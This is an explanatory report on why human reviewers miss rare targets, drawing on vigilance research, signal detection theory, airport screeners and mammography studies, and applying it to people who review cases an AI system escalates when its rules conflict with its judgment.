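# Why human reviewers miss rare cases, and what reduces the misses

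## What do reviewers of rare cases do, and how are their errors counted?

When people look for something that seldom appears, such as a weapon in hand luggage or a tumour on a screening mammogram, they miss a larger share of it than when it appears often. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. An older finding, the vigilance decrement, is that on some watch-keeping tasks people detect fewer signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer the watch goes on. Most of the evidence for both comes from laboratories, airports and clinics. Developers of AI systems have since created a similar job, in which a person reviews a stream of cases that a system could not settle to find the few that need a human decision. Research on that job is recent and sparse, so much of what one can say about it is inferred from the older work.

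### A case that reaches a reviewer

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer messages to its records office. The developers gave the system a fixed rule never to disclose a patient's data to anyone outside the hospital. The system also has a learned judgment, which is an assessment of the best action that comes from its training rather than from a written instruction. One evening a woman writes that she is a paramedic, that a man has collapsed on a train, and that she needs to know whether he takes a blood thinner. The rule requires the system to refuse, but its learned judgment favors disclosure because the answer could save the man's life. The developers have set the system to stop when it reaches a rule-judgment conflict like this one and pass the case to a human reviewer.

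Most cases in that reviewer's queue will look like this one at first but turn out to be false conflicts. Sometimes the rule detector, which determines whether the rule applies, is wrong. The sender may have mentioned a patient's name while asking about visiting hours, or the "patient data" may have been totals for a whole ward. In other cases the system lacked context. The man may have signed a consent form that covers emergency staff, or the sender may already be on his care team, and either fact resolves the conflict. A conflict is genuine if the rule applies, the sender is who she claims to be, no consent or exception covers the disclosure, and the danger is real. A person then has to choose between following the rule and disclosing the information.

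Existing review operations make a similar division. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how staff examine chats that automated systems have flagged for possible violence. The company concedes that these systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Its reviewers can escalate a flagged chat or dismiss it as low risk.

When genuine conflicts are rare, even a good detector can fill a reviewer's queue with false ones. Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 messages in a few months, and 12 contain a genuine conflict. The detector flags 10 of the 12, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the other messages, just under 1%. The reviewer therefore receives 1,000 cases, of which 10 are genuine. The positive predictive value of a flag (the share of flagged cases that are real) is 1%, although the detector handles 99% of all messages correctly. The premise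 here that most escalations are false rests on this kind of arithmetic, not on a published count from a working system.

The hospital can miss a genuine conflict in two ways. The system may never escalate it, as with 2 of the 12 above, so no person sees it, or the system may escalate it and the reviewer may dismiss it as false. Engineers can reduce the first kind of miss by making the detector more sensitive, but unless it also gets better at telling genuine conflicts from false ones, most of the extra flags will be false and genuine conflicts will make up an even smaller share of the queue. Research on rare targets applies to the second kind of miss. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

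Noticing a genuine conflict is also a different task from deciding it well. *The chatbot killer* (Financial Express), relaying a Wall Street Journal account, reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees read them. Some thought the company should inform the Canadian authorities, and others doubted that the case met the standard. The leadership decided against informing them, though the company banned the account. In February 2026 a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and police identified the user as the suspect. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits now claim the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. A miss, in the sense used here, means that a reviewer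 never recognises the case, so there is no decision to dispute. In this case several reviewers saw what was at stake, and whatever the courts find, the dispute is over what the company did next.

### Counting the outcomes

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for. In the hospital's queue it is 1%, which is low but not unusually low for screening work. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, doctors in North America can expect three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women they screen, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target on half of its trials.

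Each of the reviewer's answers has one of four outcomes. A hit is a genuine conflict that the reviewer reports, and a miss is one that the reviewer passes over. A false alarm is a false conflict that the reviewer reports as genuine, and a correct rejection is one that the reviewer dismisses. For a fairly capable reviewer, the 1,000 cases might divide as follows.

| | Genuine conflict (10 cases) | False conflict (990 cases) |
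|---|---|---|
| Reviewer answers "genuine" | 8 hits | 157 false alarms |
| Reviewer answers "no conflict" | 2 misses | 833 correct rejections |

This reviewer is right in 841 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 84%. A colleague who answers "no conflict" to every case without reading any of them is right in 990, an accuracy of 99%, but misses all 10 genuine conflicts. Accuracy is misleading when genuine conflicts are rare, because all 10 together can change it by only one percentage point. Measuring how well reviewers do their job therefore requires two separate figures, the hit rate (hits as a share of genuine cases, here 80%) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of false conflicts, here 16%).

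Positive predictive value applies to the reviewer's answers as well as to the detector's flags. Of the 165 cases this reviewer calls genuine, 8 are, or about 5%. That is five times the share in the queue, so the review helps, but about 95% of the cases the reviewer reports are still mistaken.

Nobody can fill in the whole table from the reviewer's log alone, because misses and correct rejections both appear there as dismissed cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the true answer. Later events or a more thorough second review may reveal it, or a supervisor may have included cases whose answers were already known.

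Hit rates are also hard to measure when there are few genuine cases. With 10 genuine cases in 1,000, one more miss lowers the measured hit rate by ten percentage points. Laboratory researchers deal with this by running very long experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes one in which volunteers searched images for tools over 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence, so only about 40 trials had a target. Radiologists could not read that many cases in an afternoon, since one radiologist might read thousands in a year.

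Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate and "specificity" for the share of correct rejections. Psychologists use "sensitivity" differently, and the rest of this report follows their usage.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may miss the paramedic's message because it looks just like the false conflicts around it, or may see that it looks somewhat different but want more proof before calling it genuine. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("dee-prime"), is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, apart from any leaning towards yes or no. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before answering "target". A higher c gives more misses and fewer false alarms.

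The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some strength of evidence that the conflict is genuine. This strength varies between cases, forming one bell curve for false conflicts and another, equally wide but centred higher, for genuine ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The reviewer answers "genuine" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion, which is measured from the midpoint between the centres. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains, the hit rate is the area under the genuine-conflict curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the area under the false-conflict curve above it.

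Researchers work backwards from the observed rates. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, an experiment on mental imagery and perception, uses the usual definitions, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reverse conversion is Φ (the Greek letter phi): Φ(x) is the proportion of that curve lying below x. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so Φ(0) = 0.50, and similarly Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−1) = 0.16. Solving the two definitions for the rates gives:

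hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 separates the two groups of cases fairly well and leans neither way. The hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. Applying these rates and rounding to whole cases gives the counts in the table above. The next table shows the average results for the queue of 10 genuine and 990 false conflicts as the same reviewer becomes stricter while d′ stays at 2.

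| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Positive predictive value of "genuine" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 | 5% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 | 66 | 9% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 5.0 | 23 | 18% | 97.2% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 6 | 33% | 98.7% |

At c = 1 the reviewer misses half of the genuine conflicts, about three times as many as at c = 0, though they are no worse at telling the cases apart. Most of the figures a manager is likely to watch still improve. Accuracy is higher, the reviewer sends far fewer cases onwards, and a larger share of those are genuine conflicts. A team that rewards reviewers on these figures may therefore encourage them to miss genuine conflicts. The best criterion depends on the prevalence of genuine conflicts and on how much harm each kind of error does.

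Sensitivity behaves differently, because a rise in d′ can improve both rates at once. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on sustained attention, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount an exchange from a 1961 symposium. A participant had found that practice gave observers more correct detections and fewer false ones, and thought their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion would have reduced correct detections too, so the two curves must have moved apart. For the hospital, showing the patient's consent record next to the message would probably raise d′, while urging reviewers to be less suspicious of the queue would at best lower c.

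Sensitivity and criterion summarise a reviewer's answers and do not by themselves show the mental process behind them. Klein and Feltmate point out that a person who stops attending for part of a watch has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

The theory was developed using lights and tones, but it can be applied to other things people try to detect. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Applying it to rule-judgment conflicts requires the further assumption that a reviewer's impression of a case can be placed on one scale from "clearly false" to "clearly genuine". That seems reasonable for deciding whether a conflict is real, but much less reasonable for deciding what to do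 about one.

### Rarity and time on task

The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect both reduce hits, and people easily confuse them. The vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been working. Researchers find it by comparing the later and earlier parts of a session, as Norman Mackworth did in the first major laboratory studies, from 1948 onwards. The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, regardless of time on task, and researchers find it by comparing streams of different prevalence. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence from 50% to 1% in the experiment that named the problem for visual search.

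The tasks also usually differ in how long the signal lasts. In a classic vigilance experiment, the signal is brief, and an observer who looks away misses it. A mammogram, a bag image or an escalated message stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. In this respect, the hospital's reviewer is closer to the radiologist than to Mackworth's watch-keepers.

Poor vigilance cannot account for the whole low-prevalence effect. Sessions with few targets are dull, so searchers might miss more of them simply because they are less alert. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes how researchers have tested this. They mix a common and a rare kind of target in a single session and hold the total number of targets constant, so that the searcher is equally alert for both kinds. Studies of this design have generally found that people still miss the rare kind more often.

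Most of the evidence links rarity mainly to the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a stricter criterion, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement occurs because sensitivity (d′) falls or because the criterion (c) rises as the hours pass.

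The two effects can also combine. People who monitor a display for rare targets respond more slowly and miss a larger share of them than people who monitor for frequent ones, and *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that the gap widens as the task goes on. A reviewer in the third hour of a queue at 1% prevalence may therefore miss genuine conflicts because of both effects. The hit rate for that hour alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Estimating that would require comparing it with the same reviewer's hit rate in the first hour, and with the hit rate in a queue where genuine conflicts are common.

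## Does detection fall the longer a person keeps watch?

Detection usually falls during laboratory watch-keeping tasks, with most of the loss in the first half hour. Airport baggage screeners, who must give an answer on every image, seem to lose much less. In two field studies, their hit rate fell with time only when they worked through images quickly.

### The radar problem and the clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrol flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the air force's request for help to 1943. The request went to Norman Mackworth,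 whose job included working out how long a radar operator's shift should last.

Mackworth replaced the radar set with a simpler display. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step a second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of all moves. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in half an hour, or about 0.7%. Both rates are close to the prevalence in the hospital's queue, but Mackworth's observers had about a second to judge each move.

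The observers' detection rate fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, then more slowly for the rest of it. Later experiments with many other displays showed a similar decline. According to the National Academies Press history, a 1974 review by Teichner found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes.

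Mackworth also varied what happened during the watch. Some observers worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour, then worked for another half hour, and the break restored their detection completely. Others had to listen for a telephone message while they watched the clock, and waiting for it lowered their performance. When the call came after an hour, with a request to try harder, they began to detect far more signals. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour. They knew they should be on high alert at that point and expect more signals, but this made no difference.

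The observers could apparently still see a skip after an hour at the clock, since a short message by phone restored much of their detection. It is less clear which part of the call helped. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption, because merely urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### What makes the decline larger or smaller

The pace of the task strongly affects detection. Researchers call everything the observer has to inspect an event, whether or not it is a signal, so Mackworth's clock had an event rate of 60 a minute. Observers detect fewer signals when events come at 30 a minute than when they come at 5, and their detection usually falls more over time. Several teams added signals to the faster stream until signals made up the same share of events at both rates. Observers still did worse at the faster rate, so the rarity of signals doesn't fully explain the effect.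 Irregular timing lowers detection further, because observers can't rest briefly between events.

Stronger signals reduce the decline in detection. In one experiment with pulses of sound, a sudden increase in loudness halfway through the session improved detection for the rest of it. Signals that last longer are also easier to catch, but according to the National Academies Press review, this gain stops at about four seconds. In a 1971 summary of the evidence, which Klein and Feltmate repeat, Donald Broadbent concluded that detections do not fall at all over a watch if the signal is not transient. This may be the most useful finding in the literature for people who review cases that stay on a screen, although it comes from simple laboratory displays.

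Observers also detect a larger share of signals when signals are more probable. People who trained with frequent signals did better in later sessions than people who trained with rare ones, whichever rate they then faced. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) found that the low-prevalence effect seen in ordinary search also occurs in continuous monitoring. Their volunteers watched a display of flickering discs, a task inspired by lifeguarding. Detection can fall over time even when signals aren't very rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people monitored streams in which 10, 15 or 20% of the images stayed up slightly longer than the rest, and their detection rate still declined.

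The remaining factor is memory. In a simultaneous task, everything the observer needs for the judgment is present at once, as when listening for a tone inside a burst of noise. In a successive task, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard, as when every event is a tone and the signal is a slightly louder one. Raja Parasuraman tested both tasks at 15 and 30 events a minute, in three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, as one would expect if the listeners had become stricter. Their sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate. Parasuraman and Davies had found the same pattern when they sorted the earlier experiments by type of task.

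A later meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks. They collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and calculated how far sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of each session. They divided the fall by a measure of the random variation in the data, so their figures are not changes in d′ itself. The average fall was 0.71. The table gives the averages by type of task for 136 of the conditions, as Klein and Feltmate report them, with the number of conditions in brackets. "Sensory" tasks depend on a physical difference such as brightness, and "cognitive" tasks use symbols such as digits or letters.

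| Task | Slow event rate | Fast event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, simultaneous | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sensory, successive | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Cognitive, simultaneous | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Cognitive, successive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

A faster pace goes with a larger loss in some rows but not in others, so Parasuraman's rule holds only in part. Work like the hospital reviewer's involves reading text at a fairly slow pace, so it belongs in the "slow" column of the two cognitive rows. Those two cells together contain four conditions, far too few to predict anything about such work.

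### Why detection falls

The most widely held theory is that keeping watch uses up a limited supply of mental resources. On this view, holding attention on a dull display is demanding, and the observer has less capacity left as the session goes on. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews set out this position in 2008. It fits the findings that a fast pace and a load on memory can make the decline worse, and that people report more distress and a heavier workload after a watch. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, judges that it has more support than its older rival, underload theory.

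According to underload theory, the work is too monotonous to keep anyone's attention. If so, a more complicated task ought to hold attention better, and sometimes it does. In the 1960s Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, though the observers missed many signals throughout. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detections fell over the session when the signal was any pair that differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce that rise. Jerison, by contrast, found that the decline was much steeper when people had to watch three displays instead of one. Extra difficulty has evidently helped in some experiments and harmed in others, which is hard to explain with either theory.

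Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* describes a third proposal, resource control theory, which combines elements of the other two. In this theory, the observer's total capacity stays the same, but control over it weakens, and more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. A phone call could plausibly bring that capacity back to the task at once, but it is harder to see how a call would restore capacity that had been used up.

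All three theories were designed to explain why people become worse at telling signals from non-signals. In many experiments, however, false alarms fall along with hits, which looks more like observers adopting a stricter criterion for saying "yes". One reason they might do so is that they learn how rare the signals are. They start out expecting too many signals, say "yes" too readily, and then adjust. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. Observers at first reported more signals than there were, and the number of reports then moved towards the true number. On this account, much of the vigilance decrement is people adapting to low prevalence.

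Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that, in experiments where false alarms are very rare from the start, a change of criterion can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while c rises from 0.5 in the first half of a session to 1 in the second. The hit rate falls from 93% to 84%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each half contains 100 non-signals, the most likely number of false alarms is zero in both. A false-alarm rate of zero gives no finite d′, so a researcher might substitute 0.5 false alarms in each half, a rate of 0.5%. The calculated d′ then falls from 4.1 to 3.6, although only the criterion has changed.

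The three researchers tested the idea by asking people to watch a series of words and respond to the names of four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, which were names of creatures without four legs, and these produced more false alarms than the names of ordinary objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers pooled all the non-targets, but when they compared targets with lures alone, only the criterion had changed. Critics replied that the argument leaves out much of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, but they accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts.

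One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to separate the possibilities. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. They measured how the share of "yes" answers rose with signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention stop it from reaching 100%, because an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method have confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses but not the loss of sensitivity.

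Gyles and colleagues then applied the approach to a task that depends more on judgment than on eyesight. Participants saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and had to decide which of two overlapping sets of numbers they came from, which meant estimating the readings' average. One trial in five was a signal. The team fitted a model that allowed for lapses, trials on which an inattentive participant guesses, and compared the first four minutes with the last four. Lapses became more common, and participants guessed "no" on a larger share of them. But their estimates also became more precise. These changes partly offset one another, so participants' answers changed little overall.

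Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, required an answer on every trial so they could distinguish a judgment of "no signal" from a failure to respond. Their volunteers classed each image in a stream as short or long, and 10% were long. Over the session, hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion rose, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Volunteers also failed to respond more often, but this did not account for the change in criterion. This is a conference abstract about a single task, but its design is closer than most to the work of case reviewers, who also have to answer every case.

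A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the decline, with lapses adding to it. Sensitivity may still fall on fast tasks that put a heavy load on memory. The cause matters because rest might reduce lapses but would do little for a person who has correctly learned that nearly every case is a "no".

### Baggage screeners at work

Airport screeners spend long periods looking for things that seldom appear, so their work resembles watch-keeping, but Buser points out several differences. Screeners search cluttered images for many kinds of object and have to decide about every bag. Bombs are extremely rare, but other forbidden items, such as bottles of liquid, turn up often. Any of these differences could reduce the fall in detection over time.

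In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners in a laboratory over four one-hour blocks. From the first hour to the fourth, the screeners' hits and false alarms fell and they answered faster, but their sensitivity did not decline, which is again the pattern of a stricter criterion. The researchers compared whole hours, so their results cannot show what happens within the first 20 or 30 minutes, when laboratory vigilance falls fastest.

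European Union rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener must take a 10-minute break or move to another position at the checkpoint. Buser, citing an airport security expert, reports that the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, because there was little evidence from baggage screening. Some airports now want longer sessions because they have moved the screens to a separate room, and staff lose time walking to and from it.

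In a direct test published in 2020, Buser and her co-authors had 71 professional screeners inspect images of cabin baggage for an hour on two occasions, three to five weeks apart. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. On one occasion half of the images contained a gun, a knife or a bomb, and on the other, one in eight did. The test moved to a fresh set of 72 images every five minutes. The researchers scored only the first 24 of each set, which everyone had time to finish, so that fast and slow screeners were scored on the same images.

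Sensitivity did not fall over the hour in either group. It rose slightly between the first 20 minutes and the second, perhaps because the screeners were warming up. The researchers measured sensitivity with d<sub>a</sub>, a variant of d′ that allows the evidence to vary more among bags with a threat than among harmless ones. Breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms or sensitivity, but the screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

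The screeners' criterion did change, in a direction that depended on how common threats were. When one bag in eight held a threat, they became stricter after the first 20 minutes and their false alarms fell. When half of the bags held one, they became more lenient and their false alarms rose. After that the criterion stayed steady in both conditions. Fatigue alone is unlikely to make people more willing to report a threat just because threats are common, so this is good evidence that the screeners were adjusting to what they saw. They knew the proportions beforehand but adjusted only after experiencing them.

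Even the lower prevalence in this experiment, 12.5%, was far higher than an airport's, and misses had no serious consequences. Buser's team therefore then studied screeners working in a remote room at an international airport. They randomly assigned 50 screeners to two groups. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time but was free to stop earlier, and the other kept to the 20-minute rule. The analysis covered the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions over the four months, 22 in the first group and 19 in the second. The researchers measured hits with the airport's threat image projection, which inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

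In the results, published in 2023, hit rates fell with time on task only when task load (the number of images analysed per minute) was high. As a session went on, screeners also rejected fewer bags and spent less time on each image. Those who worked longer sessions did not report more distress. Screeners differed widely in how well they performed and how long they chose to work.

Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, which makes the result harder to interpret. The figures for the fortieth or fiftieth minute come mostly from people who felt able to continue. A fixed 60-minute shift would also keep tired screeners at the screen, and their hit rates might be lower.

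An earlier field study also found an effect of pace. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analysed projected-threat data from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by two percentage points as sessions went on, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds. The data did not include false alarms, so Meuter and Lacherez could not tell whether screeners had become less able to spot threats or less willing to report them.

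### Shift length and self-paced review

These studies don't show that 20 minutes is the point at which baggage screeners begin to fail. Buser suggests that airports could make their sessions more flexible and consider 30 to 40 minutes. That seems reasonable for a remote room with a moderate flow of images, but less so for a crowded checkpoint, where the load is likely to be high and any fall in hits would matter most. Limiting images per minute might protect detection better than limiting session length, although no study here has compared the two. Breaks may still be worthwhile for the screeners' sake, because the group without them reported distress.

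The hospital's reviewer reads messages that stay on the screen and sets the pace, at least until the queue grows or a manager imposes a quota. If Broadbent was right about signals that do not vanish, detection should stay fairly steady as the watch goes on. This is an inference from other kinds of work, because none of the screeners or volunteers had to read a message and judge whether a rule applied to it.

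The sizes of the effects also suggest that the rarity of cases is a greater danger than the length of the watch. In a queue with 10 genuine conflicts, the two-point fall in detection that Meuter and Lacherez found would lead to 0.2 more missed conflicts on average. The 23-point rise in misses that Wolfe and colleagues found when they cut prevalence from 50% to 1% would lead to more than two. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

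A long session could still do harm. A reviewer who behaved like the airport screeners would work faster and pass on fewer cases as the session continued, and a manager who looked only at the log might well mistake this for growing skill. If the change came from learning how rare genuine conflicts are, a break would probably not reverse it, because breaks did not affect the criterion in Buser's experiment.

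## How much more often are rare targets missed, and do experts miss them too?

In most experiments, the share of targets that people miss is two to four times as large when 1 to 4% of images contain a target as when half do. Professional training does not seem to prevent this. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, although only one of the studies below measured the effect during their normal work.

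### Tools, guns and knives

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers a simplified baggage-screening task. Each display showed semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, overlapping like the contents of a suitcase in an X-ray. The volunteers had to decide whether any object was a tool, and each display stayed on the screen until they answered.

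In the experiment mentioned earlier, volunteers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10%, and 30% at 1%. The miss rate rose more between 10% and 1% prevalence (14 percentage points) than between 50% and 10% (9 points).

They almost never reported a tool that was not there, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. d′ is unreliable at such a low rate, as in the vigilance experiments with almost no false alarms, so the experiment cannot show whether they missed so many tools because their sensitivity changed or because their criterion did.

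Wolfe describes a more realistic test in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Untrained observers searched images of bags for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were among 1,000 bags. Searching 1,000 bags takes far longer than searching 40, so tiredness may have added to the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because people also miss the rarer of two kinds of target more often within a single session.

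### Items that almost never appear

Researchers cannot easily study targets much rarer than 1% in the laboratory, because at a prevalence of 0.1% a volunteer would have to search 20,000 images to encounter 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for contraband.

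The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million trials with 78 kinds of prohibited item, from scissors and water bottles to guns and dynamite. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players missed them in 73% of their appearances. They missed items that appeared more than 1% of the time in only 8% of appearances. Mitroff told the association that his team had since collected about 1.5 billion trials and had repeated the finding several times.

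Across the whole range, each tenfold fall in an item's frequency lowered players' hit rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. This logarithmic relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation in hit rates (adjusted R² = 0.92).

In the phone game, unlike the bag experiment, the rare items were different objects from the common ones, and some may have been harder to see. Players had also had less practice recognising them. These differences could make the effect of rarity look larger than it is, though they would have to match how rare each item was very closely to produce such a regular curve.

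The finding matters because a rare class of target can include forms that are far rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases show cancer but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of cancer. Similarly, ten of the 1,000 cases in the hospital's queue are genuine conflicts, but perhaps only one involves an emergency caller like the paramedic. If reviewers respond to the frequency of each kind of case, as the players seemed to, they would be especially likely to miss that one.

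### Radiologists in a screening clinic

Missing a stick of dynamite in a game has little consequence for the player, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested specialists at a Boston hospital who believed they were reading real patients' mammograms.

The researchers assembled 100 cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at the original screening and missed others that were visible in retrospect. The women without cancer had shown no sign of it for at least two more years. Over nine months, the team slipped these cases under invented names into the screening work of 14 radiologists, who had between 5 and 30 years of experience. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, who learned that it was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal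 report. None of the 14 reported noticing beforehand that a case did not belong.

Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases now showed cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was the same among the six radiologists who took part in both phases. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to see.

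Both prevalence and setting changed between the two phases. The radiologists moved from a clinic, where a positive report would bring a patient back for more tests, to a laboratory, where it would have no consequences. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not avoid this. Radiologists would notice at once if half, or even a tenth, of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require radiologists to read thousands of normal cases. Evans and colleagues also argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. That is reasonable, but the settings may have differed in other ways too. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared clinical and laboratory readings of the same mammograms and concluded that laboratory results may not represent performance in the clinic well.

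The error rates give another reason for caution. Putting them into the formulas for d′ and c gives the following values.

| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The radiologists were stricter in the clinic, as expected, but they also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, which is not a usual effect of rarity. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 while false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen only to about 17%. This calculation is rough, because it combines many readers and the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from 50 healthy cases. If the true rate there was 11%, which a sample of that size can barely exclude, a stricter criterion alone would explain almost the whole rise in misses. The study is still good evidence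 that experienced radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, but the gap of 18 percentage points may overstate the effect of rarity.

### Airport screeners

Specialists who examine cervical smears also make different errors when abnormal smears are rare, according to earlier work that Evans and colleagues cite. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained airport security officers missed rare targets too. Unlike the untrained observers in the earlier bag experiment, the officers had been trained for the job, so a lack of training cannot fully explain the effect.

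New officers have had little time to learn on the job. The working screeners in Buser's hour-long test had more experience, and they too changed how readily they reported threats as prevalence changed. But threats were too common in that test to show how many weapons they would miss at 1% prevalence.

### A study that found no effect

An earlier laboratory study of chest images seems to contradict these findings. In 2003, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for lung nodules, interstitial disease (which affects the tissue around the lungs' air sacs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), each at five levels of prevalence. The readers rated their confidence that each abnormality was present, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC did not change significantly with prevalence.

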